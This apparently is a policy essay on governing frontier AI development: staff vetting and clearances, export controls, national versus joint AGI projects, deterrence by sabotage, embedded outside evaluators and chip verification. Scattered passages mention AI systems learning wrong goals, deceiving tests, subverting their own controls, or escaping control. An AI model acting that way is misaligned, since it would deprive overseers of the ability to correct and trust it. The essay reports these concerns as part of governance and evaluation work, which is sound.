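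AI laboratories have quickly expanded their checks on staff. The recruitment data firm Revelio Labs counted 33 job postings at Anthropic in 2026 for work against insider threats, up from 14 in 2025, according to the Chinese news site Huxiu. OpenAI's postings rose from 9 to 22, and one of them, for a senior investigator, requires an American security clearance. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI is hiring from the CIA. These recruits know how foreign spies work, but other governments in a joint project might not want former American intelligence officers investigating their scientists.

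**Government-assisted vetting.** A company can call an applicant's former employers, but it can't search intelligence files for her contacts with a foreign military. In June 2026, a presidential memorandum told the Pentagon, the Energy Department and the intelligence agencies to help willing AI companies protect their most advanced models, and it listed "assisting with personnel vetting" as one possible form of help. In *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*, Khawam and Schnabel (2026) argue that the government should publish a vetting framework based on the risk each person poses, so that foreign researchers can keep working at American laboratories.

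On 12 June, a week after that memorandum, the administration did nearly the opposite when the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to Mythos 5 or Fable 5, even inside the United States. Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it suspended both models worldwide and cut off its own foreign staff's access. The department lifted the controls on 30 June, but Khawam and Schnabel point out that it could impose them on another model. They also cite a report that officials had considered barring foreign employees from frontier models altogether, until the industry objected.

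Export rules can affect safety work even when the model itself is unrestricted. An engineer testing whether a model can help design a biological weapon may see answers that the law treats as controlled technology. Khawam and Schnabel warn that showing those answers to a foreign colleague could count as an export.

Requiring security clearances and classifying research are separate powers. A government could require clearances at an AI laboratory without making its methods secret by law. Classification would also keep those methods from university researchers who had never worked for the laboratory but wanted to check its results.

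### What a citizens-only rule would remove

According to ClearanceJobs' *Security clearances for non-U.S. citizens*, Executive Order 12968 restricts American clearances to citizens. A future president could replace that order. *Security Assurances for Personnel & Facilities*, from DCSA, the Pentagon agency that handles contractors' clearances, describes the exception for foreigners, called a *Limited Access Authorization*. The authorization covers one project and ends with it. It goes no higher than Secret, but the applicant still has to go through a Tier 5 investigation, the kind used for the next level up, Top Secret.

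The exception is meant to be rare. A Defense Department checklist reproduced by ATO Pathways requires that the foreigner have an unusual skill that a defence project urgently needs, and that no citizen who has a clearance or could get one is available. The foreigner cannot start work while the application is pending. A laboratory might meet these conditions for a few exceptional scientists, but not for a large part of its staff.

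Mint's report on spying says that OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google employ "large numbers of foreign nationals" and that much of the world's top AI talent comes from China. The share of foreign-born staff would overstate the effect of a citizens-only rule, because many immigrants have become citizens. The laboratories' staff lists are not public, so take an invented team of 100:

| Status | Number | Allowed under a citizens-only rule? | Allowed under a ban on "foreign persons"? |
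|---|---|---|---|
| Citizens by birth | 45 | Yes | Yes |
| Naturalised citizens | 15 | Yes | Yes |
| Permanent residents | 20 | No | Yes |
| Visa holders | 20 | No | No |

Of the 55 immigrants on this team, a citizens-only rule would remove 40. A ban like the one in the Commerce Department's letter would remove only 20, because American export law generally treats permanent residents like citizens. Ding became a permanent resident in 2021, so only the first rule would have stopped him.

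The loss could be worse than 40% of the team's work. Suppose five of the 100 people understand a crucial training method, and knowing it is unrelated to citizenship. The chance that all five are citizens is (60 × 59 × 58 × 57 × 56) ÷ (100 × 99 × 98 × 97 × 96), or about 7%, so the rule would have about a 93% chance of removing at least one of them. Some of the people removed might also take their knowledge to a foreign competitor.

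### Whether allied clearances could staff a joint project

Allies can recognise one another's clearances without issuing a common one. Suppose an American company with a NATO contract wants to show NATO secrets to a Norwegian employee. DCSA requires a letter from the NATO contracting authority confirming that she needs access, and the Norwegian government confirms her clearance. She can then see NATO secrets for that contract only, and would need another letter for a second contract.

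This procedure establishes that Norway trusts her, but she cannot see American secrets unless the United States separately agrees to release them. Likewise, American citizens whom NATO employs directly can see American secrets only if the US government has cleared them for release to NATO.

A joint AI project would therefore need its own category of secrets, belonging to all the members. The members could put every method the project discovers into that category from the start. If the United States had already classified an American company's earlier methods, it would have to agree to release them before foreign colleagues could build on them.

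NATO and the Five Eyes intelligence partnership together include seven of the nine founding countries in MacAskill's Intelsat for AGI. The United States, Britain, Canada, the Netherlands and Germany belong to NATO, and Five Eyes adds Australia and New Zealand. Japan and South Korea are in neither, so the project would have to rely on separate agreements with them. The citizenship rule applies even to close intelligence partners. A British engineer cannot get an ordinary American clearance, so the project would have to accept her British one.

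Level 5, RAND's highest level for insights, conflicts more directly with joint projects. It limits access to people cleared under one country's system and bars routine sharing with foreign governments or foreign staff. If applied literally, no joint project could reach it. The benchmark does accept an "equivalent verification process", and the members could try to build one with common standards. But a spy would need to get past only the weakest member's checks, so each country would want the right to audit the others.

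Mutual recognition of clearances would be much less useful if China were a member. A Chinese clearance would show that an engineer is loyal to the Chinese government, which is what worries the Americans, and Chinese officials would feel the same about an American clearance. The members would have to either let scientists from every country learn all the methods, with vetting used only to keep out non-members, or share the finished models and keep the methods from one another, much as Urenco supplies sealed centrifuges. Sharing the methods would be hard to reverse, because scientists would still remember them after their government left the project.

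### Who can check an AGI trained in secret

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, argues that training AGI in secret is unsafe because too few people could check it. Evidence that a model has learned the wrong goals might be subtle. The people inside a secret project would have built the model themselves and might be racing to finish it, so they could easily miss or dismiss a warning that an outsider would take seriously.

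A hidden flaw is more likely to be found when more people review the work. If each competent reviewer has a 5% chance of noticing the flaw, ten independent reviewers have a 40% chance of finding it (1 − 0.95¹⁰), and 100 have a 99.4% chance. Real reviewers are less independent, and if they all rely on the same faulty test, the hundredth adds little. An outside group that designs its own test could therefore be worth more than many extra employees.

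A secret project can give outsiders security clearances and let them inspect its work. Governments already clear outside scientists to advise on secret weapons, and 100 cleared AI researchers could examine a model without publishing anything useful to a thief. This addresses the concern about too few inspectors fairly well, but it does less to ensure their independence, because the government running the project would choose them and could withdraw their clearances. An inspector who thought the project was ignoring a serious danger could not show her evidence to other scientists or the public.

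Compartments would also make inspection harder. An inspector confined to one compartment could confirm that the training data were clean without learning that another team had changed the model's goals. She would need access to the whole project, but she would then know more of its secrets than almost anyone working there, which would make her a valuable recruit for foreign spies.

The project would depend less on cleared inspectors if it published its safety rules and test results, as Brundage proposes for his CERN for AI. But outsiders would still have to trust someone inside to report the results honestly.

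A joint project has an advantage here, because inspectors from several governments would not all depend on the same government for their jobs and clearances. But they could not use the American exception for foreigners to enter a US laboratory that required clearances, because the Defense Department's checklist excludes anyone who represents a foreign government. The United States and the Netherlands, for example, would need to agree in advance which secrets a Dutch inspector could see and whom she could tell if she found something wrong.

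## Which near-term steps fit both outcomes and which commit to one

A right of entry for Dutch inspectors would matter only to a joint project, while a citizens-only rule would suit only a national one. Most near-term steps are harder to place. Four questions help:

1. Does the step work unchanged under either outcome? A limit on the data leaving a building does, whoever owns the building.
2. What would it cost to undo? A company can let a contract lapse, but nobody can easily take a merged industry apart.
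3. Who gains a veto? After 1946, no president could resume atomic sharing with Britain without going to Congress.
4. How will rival states read it? China will respond to what it thinks a step is for, whatever Washington intended.

The question about rivals is the hardest to answer because it depends on how governments behave when they think someone else may soon have superintelligence. Two papers offer theories in which rivals would not wait passively, but the theories differ on what could restrain everyone.

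### Whether a race defeats its own purpose

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, accept the assumptions behind a race to superintelligence for the sake of argument, then try to show that they are also reasons not to race:

1. The first state to build superintelligence gains a decisive military advantage. For this to happen, capability has to jump abruptly, since rivals could keep up with gradual progress, and the new system has to be able to defeat nuclear deterrence.
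2. Governments act rationally to survive, and they know about this advantage.
3. A nuclear-armed rival would therefore see an American project as a threat to its existence. It might risk a limited attack, with hackers or conventional weapons, to stop the project before it finished.
4. A system that can defeat every army is also a mortal danger to its maker if it escapes control. The abrupt jump leaves little time to learn how to control it.
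5. If control succeeds, the few people in command could overpower everyone else in their own country. The United States could win the race and lose the democracy it was racing to protect.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that the US and Chinese governments should both prefer mutual restraint to a race. They argue that good security wouldn't make racing safe for the United States, because China would keep up if it could steal the project's work and would have more reason to attack if it couldn't. They see only three ways to avoid this dilemma, and reject them all. China might not have noticed what superintelligence means, but then nobody would need to race it. The United States might try to hide the project, but the data centres would be too big to hide. Or China might hold off attacking because it expects to win, but that implies a race so close that nobody could spare time for safety.

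They model the choice as a *trust dilemma*, in which each side would rather hold back if the other does, but would rather race than be the only one holding back. These are the payoffs to the United States:

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| US holds back | 10 | 0 |
| US races | 2 | 1 |

(Read in the usual order, their printed table has the 2 and the 0 the other way round, which would make restraint best whatever China did. The version here follows their text.)

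If American officials think China will hold back with probability *p*, restraint is worth 10*p* on average and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. Restraint is better whenever *p* is above 1/9, or about 11%. The payoffs are only illustrative, but they show why Katzke and Futerman think an agreement could survive with imperfect inspection, since each side needs less confidence in the other when the race looks worse.

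This result depends on valuing a solo win at 2. An official who valued it at 12 would race whatever China did, and the trust dilemma would become a prisoner's dilemma. Katzke and Futerman would answer that nobody can consistently believe in the decisive advantage and ignore the dangers that come with it. But an official could believe in both and still think the dangers are small. In their own example, the United States gives itself a 10% chance of losing control and thinks there is a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence if America doesn't. A government that fears both disasters equally will build it. If a way of checking on China lowered the 20% estimate to below 10%, the government would decide not to build.

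An official can want a national project without believing the first premise. She might want to protect the weights, or to keep a general lead in technology, which Katzke and Futerman agree doesn't require a race to superintelligence. Their argument is therefore strong against the Commission's programme for "racing to and acquiring" AGI, but much weaker against a slow government project that doesn't seek dominance. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) use a mathematical model in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* to argue, along similar lines, that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence.

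The sharpest disagreement is over enforcement. Katzke and Futerman think the prospect of war may be enough enforcement once leaders understand the danger. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) objects to moratorium proposals in general, arguing that armed forces want the capabilities a moratorium would forbid and that each side would suspect the other of secret work and continue its own.

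### Deterrence by sabotage

Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang ran the data company Scale AI when they wrote. They would replace trust with a threat, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age. Their reasoning has five steps:

1. A rival's superintelligence threatens a state's survival whether the rival controls it or loses control of it.
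2. States can find out about such a project, because satellites can see the site and spies can read the staff's messages.
3. States can disable it fairly cheaply, and its owner cannot prevent this.
4. Every government knows all of this.
5. No government therefore dares to make a bid for dominance, and superintelligence arrives later, after states have had time to agree on inspections.

Hendrycks and colleagues arrange the possible attacks in a ladder of escalation. It starts with spying, followed by covert sabotage, such as corrupting a training run so that the finished model performs poorly. Then come open cyberattacks on cooling systems or power stations, missile strikes on data centres, and finally wider hostilities. They want governments to make the ladder public so that nobody mistakes a cyberattack for the start of a war.

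The claim that owners can't protect themselves rests partly on how slow and expensive it would be to build underground. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that construction could take three to five times as long as usual and that total spending could reach several hundred billion dollars. Money is a weaker obstacle now that American companies spend on that scale in a single year. The delay still matters, and so do insiders, because building underground doesn't keep them out.

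*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) accepts that mutual sabotage may be the default, but points out that it is stable only if each side can see and disrupt the other's work. Its historical examples are cyberattacks on the Iranian and North Korean nuclear programmes and Allied sabotage of Germany's during the Second World War. All three were one-sided, so they show that a state can damage a rival's programme, but nobody has tested whether two states that can both do this will refrain from doing so.

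*Against racing to AGI* (2025) objects that the threat could itself start a war. If better defences made hacking and covert sabotage impossible, a rival would have to choose between doing nothing and attacking a data centre with missiles. Hendrycks and colleagues recognise that fortification is dangerous and compare it to missile defence, which the United States and the Soviet Union limited by treaty in 1972 so that neither would feel safe enough to strike first.

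It is also unclear what should trigger an attack. Hendrycks and colleagues list the choice of thresholds among the problems with no final solution. A company can gradually hand over its research to AI systems without crossing an obvious line, so a government might attack too early or, more likely, keep waiting for a clearer sign.

Neither paper gives a reason to think that China would welcome a joint project that left it out. Hendrycks and colleagues put a CERN for AI in the same category as an American Manhattan Project, because both would seek a monopoly. To Beijing, Intelsat for AGI would look like an American-majority project with eight junior partners. Inviting China to buy equity would help. So would letting it see what the project was training, which a national project could also do.

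### The test applied

| Step | Works under either outcome? | Cost of undoing it | Who gains a veto | How rivals will probably read it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight security | Yes, apart from keys and inspectors | Low | Whoever holds the keys | As defence, unless it hides the project | Compatible |
| Employer vetting | Yes, without a nationality rule | Low | The company | Hardly at all | Compatible |
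| Citizens-only clearances | No | High | The US government | As preparation for a national project | Committing |
| Classifying methods | No | Very high if Congress does it by statute | Officials or Congress | As a secret race | Committing |
| Merging laboratories | Partly | Very high | Whoever runs the merged project | As a bid for dominance | Mostly committing |
| Legal monopoly | Depends on who receives it | Moderate at first, then high | Whoever grants exemptions | As a bid for dominance, unless it binds the government too | Depends on the wording |
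| Siting data centres | Partly | Very high | The host country | By whether they can see and reach the site | Committing by degrees |
| Export controls on chips | Tracking does; denial may not | Moderate | Chipmaking countries | As containment, if China is the target | Depends on the target |
| Embedded evaluators | Yes, with different evaluators | Low | So far, the company | As mildly reassuring | Compatible |
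| Verifying computer use | Yes | Low for reporting, higher for off switches | Whoever holds an off switch | As reassuring, if they can use it too | Compatible |

The entries are judgements. Several could change with the details of a law or contract.

### Weights, staff and secrecy

Securing model weights is the step most often proposed as fitting both outcomes, but Hendrycks and colleagues think governments should stop short of the highest level of security. They would protect weights from terrorists and disloyal employees but consider protection from the strongest states implausible. They think pursuing that protection would take years, cause American companies to lose much of their foreign talent, and make sabotage more likely, because a rival that can no longer spy on a project can't tell how close the project is to success and may assume it is very close.

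That is a good reason to be careful about SL5, but it applies to hiding a project more than to securing its weights. Foreign inspectors could confirm the size of a training run without access to the weights. An SL5 laboratory would still depend on power lines and cooling plant, so its rivals would have options other than missiles. A sudden move to SL5 is risky if no inspections replace what rivals used to learn from spies. A government could avoid this risk by offering some inspection before it imposed the strictest controls.

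To help employers vet staff, Hendrycks and colleagues would change laws that discourage thorough background checks and have the government tell companies about people who lost jobs at other laboratories because they were serious security risks. A list of these people would be easy to start, but mistakes on it could be hard to correct. A researcher listed by mistake might be unable to find work in the industry, and a joint project might inherit the list without seeing the evidence behind it. The companies would need a way for people to appeal.

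A rule against foreign staff has much bigger drawbacks. Hendrycks and colleagues say that at most American AI companies a double-digit percentage of researchers are Chinese nationals, and that many of the other staff would struggle to get a clearance. Driving Chinese researchers away might help China more than their spying would. Whether such a rule commits to one outcome depends on which foreigners it excludes. A rule barring only Chinese nationals would be compatible with the founding membership of Intelsat for AGI but not with MAGIC, which is meant to have China as a champion. Barring everyone except Americans would rule out both.

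Classification commits a government more firmly when Congress requires it than when an executive order does, because an order is easier to withdraw. An act of Congress interrupted nuclear sharing between the United States and Britain for twelve years. Either kind of classification stops research from being published, and published research is one of the few ways a rival can follow American progress without spying.

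### Merging laboratories and banning the rest

Merging the laboratories would settle one of a joint project's major decisions in advance, even though it seems to suit both national and joint projects. Suppose that the United States merged its laboratories in 2027 and agreed to Intelsat for AGI in 2029. Choosing which company gets the contract would be one of the members' few major decisions, but the merger would have left only one American candidate.

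Merging the companies is also close to irreversible. A court could split the merged company, but the resulting companies would share the same methods, staff and habits, so the variety that Hadshar and Davidson value would be gone. Forethought suggests that China might respond by centralising its own laboratories and also trying to slow the American project, for example by blockading Taiwan.

A legal monopoly is harder to classify, because MAGIC would also start from national bans on frontier training. The same law could therefore prepare for an international laboratory or give the Pentagon control of the whole field.

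Whether a legal limit on the size of training runs favours a national project depends on its exemptions. If the law forbids everyone, including the federal government, to train models above a certain size, it favours no project, and China could regard it as restraint. If it exempts a project that the president names, it creates a national monopoly whose managers will fight to keep it. The chip order under the Defense Production Act that Hastings-Woodhouse describes would also favour one project. A law could postpone the choice by expiring after two years, or by ending the exemption if the United States joins an international project.

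### Where the computers are and who can buy chips

The decision to build a data centre in a particular place is harder to reverse than most laws, because the data centre cannot be moved. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend remote sites, so that an attack would not kill people in a city. Katzke and Futerman point out that very strict security probably means concentrating the work in one place, which a rival could destroy in a single strike. Dividing the computers between sites would limit the damage from a strike, but the draft SL5 standard makes it difficult to train one model across several sites.

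Building a secure centre in Texas doesn't rule out a joint project, which could use an American site if its members accepted that the United States could seize it. But if every secure centre were in Texas, the other members would have no site to hold in return. To keep both outcomes open, the United States and its allies could build a second secure centre in another country, such as Canada, before agreeing what to use it for. This would make the programme more expensive and add another site to defend. A bunker would cost more, commit them further, and make a rival wonder what it was for.

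Export controls on chips can serve several purposes, some of which suit a joint project better than others. Hendrycks and colleagues want each sale of advanced AI chips to require a licence that names the buyer and any planned resale, and they want officials to visit to check that the chips are still there. This would stop smuggling and give a joint project the chip register it needs to enforce a ban. They think China might do the same with its own chips, because no superpower wants terrorists to have them. After the Soviet collapse, the United States paid to secure Russian uranium to keep it from terrorists.

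Denying China all chips fits a national project and any joint project without China. The controls would have to end before a project like MAGIC could begin, and by then China would have spent years building its own chip industry. Controls that affect allies are even worse for a joint project. The shutdown of Fable 5 in June 2026, for example, gave America's most likely partners a reason to build their own models.

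### Outside evaluators inside the laboratories

In September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Sam Altman of OpenAI each promised to place independent evaluators inside their companies. Altman said the evaluators would have "employee-like access", according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). If companies kept such promises, outsiders could watch a model during training, talk to the engineers and report what they found. Outsiders had not routinely done this before, and a joint project would depend on it.

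Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) named Accenture as the first partner on 18 September, and said each company expected to invest at least $1 billion in the field over five years. It also said there were no standards for what evaluators should see or how they should report, and no settled way to pay for them. *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, a Reuters report in The Indian Express, cites two people who said that, in difficult negotiations, Anthropic and OpenAI both still wanted strict control over what evaluators published as late as 5 October. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking to approve the full text of reports.

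Ten days later, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had begun giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* gives the terms. Six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They aren't allowed to see customer data, legally privileged documents or the model's architecture. Anthropic can't veto their findings, though it can remove narrowly defined details, and METR can object in public without revealing what Anthropic removed. Newer evaluators have less access and need approval to publish.

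OpenAI followed on 16 November with OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which named four organisations:

| Evaluator | What it examines | Known limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert their own alignment or controls | Six people for four months |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run; later, its monitoring | One training run in the first phase |
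| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own alignment tests catch deception and similar behaviour | Six weeks |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* supply the details in the first and third rows.

These terms are narrower than Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that only two of the four evaluators seemed able to talk to employees at all, and that none could read the company's internal messages. Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantial conversation with an employee who isn't on an approved list. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo as saying it can't publish what employees say unless OpenAI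 confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though Apollo may tell readers that OpenAI declined to confirm something. Mowshowitz thinks the evaluators are well chosen and the work is worth doing, but that the pilot doesn't meet Altman's pledge. OpenAI says it expects to deepen the arrangements, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company as saying the arrangements support its commitments under the White House Accord.

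Embedded evaluation is easy to undo, perhaps too easy. A company can let a six-week contract lapse, and no evaluator can stop a training run. Before Apollo Research's pilot began, its *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warned that such work may "not amount to much" if the findings don't affect decisions. The companies also choose who evaluates them, which neither a national board nor a foreign government would accept.

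The evaluators themselves might not transfer to either project, because a national one would want people with clearances and a joint one would want people chosen by several governments. The practice of giving outsiders access without revealing everything would transfer to both. Companies and evaluators argue most about information that is both a trade secret and evidence of danger, and Dutch inspectors in an American laboratory would have the same argument with their hosts. METR's right to say publicly that it disagrees with a deletion is a workable way to handle such disputes. An inspector with that right could at least tell her own government that the host had hidden something, and her government could decide how worried to be.

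### Checking what computers are used for

If the United States and China agreed not to train any model with more than 10^27 operations, each would want to know how many chips the other had, where those chips were and what they were being used for.

Counting chips starts with sales records and inspections. Satellite images can help find very large undeclared data centres, which need big buildings and a lot of power. At declared sites, cameras designed to reveal tampering could confirm that the chips had not been removed.

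A chip could also report roughly where it is. A trusted computer at a known place sends it a message and times the reply. Light travels 300 kilometres in a thousandth of a second, so if the reply takes four thousandths, the signal has travelled at most 1,200 kilometres there and back, and the chip is at most 600 kilometres away. Using several computers in different places narrows down the location. Hendrycks and colleagues think the method is accurate to tens or hundreds of kilometres, which is usually enough to identify the country.

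Finding out what a chip is doing is harder. The chip could produce a signed record of the software it is running, or need permission to switch from running models to training them. It could also refuse to connect to chips that are not on an approved list, since chips that can't join large groups are of little use for frontier training.

Inspectors who only count chips could miss 10,000 of them without missing a forbidden model, at least at first. If each chip performs 10^15 operations per second and does useful work 40% of the time, 10,000 hidden chips would perform 4 × 10^18 useful operations per second. They would need 2.5 × 10^8 seconds, or almost eight years, to reach the limit of 10^27 operations, while 100,000 hidden chips would need about 290 days. But if better methods keep halving the computing power needed every eight months, after two years the 10,000 chips could produce an equally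 capable model in about a year, without reaching the limit. The limit would therefore have to keep falling, and inspectors would have to find smaller and smaller groups of chips.

Katzke and Futerman draw on the political scientists Coe and Vaynman to explain why governments rarely agree to inspection. A state has to reveal enough to prove it is keeping its promise, but not so much that it weakens its security. This is easiest when the forbidden activity looks different from ordinary business and takes place separately. Katzke and Futerman think superintelligence projects meet both conditions because they need the largest data centres.

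That argument was more convincing in 2024 than it is now. The companies that train frontier models also sell them, and they use the same kinds of chip to train models and to run them for customers. In reinforcement learning, where a model learns from its own attempts at a task, much of the computing goes into running the model, so a training run can look a lot like normal use. Katzke and Futerman acknowledge that their case would weaken if developers could spread training over many sites or needed far less computing power.

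One possible solution is an AI inspector that examines the code inside the building and reports only whether the site complies, so no foreigner sees anything secret. Hendrycks and colleagues call this speculative. Both governments would also have to trust the inspector, and each would suspect the other of tampering with it.

As of 2026, governments could use existing methods to count and roughly locate most of the chips in large data centres, if they agreed to. Proof of what a chip is running is less reliable, because commercial chips may not withstand a physical attack and a government that wanted to cheat would have the chips in its possession. Anthropic's October prototype for checking which weights produced an output has not been used to convince a hostile government. The incident channel between Washington and Beijing would not provide this kind of verification.

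Research of this kind is useful under either outcome. A national project could use it to show China that it was keeping within limits, or to check that China was, and a joint project couldn't enforce its ban without it. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that chips might need regular permission from their supplier to keep working. If only American officials could give that permission, they could shut down any allied data centre that used the chips, so few allies would buy them willingly. Allies would have much less reason to object if a shutdown required several governments to act together, or if the chips only sent reports.

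### How a forecast can fulfil itself

Expecting a national project is not enough reason for a government to start preparing for one, as the following invented numbers illustrate.

Suppose a step that fits both outcomes, such as research on verification, is worth 5 whether a national or a joint project follows. Suppose also that a step that commits to one outcome, such as a citizens-only rule, is worth 9 if a national project follows and −4 if a joint one does. If the probability of a national project is *p*, the committing step is worth 9*p* − 4(1 − *p*) on average, or 13*p* − 4. This is more than 5 only when *p* is above 9/13, or about 69%.

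| Probability of a national project | Compatible step | Committing step |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 2.5 |
| 60% | 5 | 3.8 |
| 69% | 5 | 5 |
| 75% | 5 | 5.75 |
| 90% | 5 | 7.7 |

Officials who put the probability of a national project at 60% should choose the compatible step. Suppose they take the committing one anyway. Foreign researchers leave, allies begin to plan their own laboratory, and China speeds up, which makes a national project look more urgent and raises its probability to 75%. The committing step is now worth 5.75, and the officials can say that events have proved them right, even though their own decision caused those events. At 75%, the next committing step with the same payoffs will pass the 69% test.

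An official could count this effect from the beginning. If the step will raise the probability by 15 percentage points, it scores higher than the compatible one from about 54%, so the scores favor taking it at 60%. But they leave out how much better or worse a national project is than a joint one, because the 9 and the −4 measure only how well the step fits whichever project arrives.

Suppose she thinks a joint project would be better for the country by *D* points. The step moves 15 percentage points of probability from the joint outcome to the national one, which loses 0.15*D points. It gains only 0.75 points (5.75 minus 5), so it is a mistake whenever *D* is more than 5. If she prefers a national project, *D* is negative and the step looks even better, but then she is choosing the outcome and should defend it as a choice, without appealing to a forecast that her own decision has changed.
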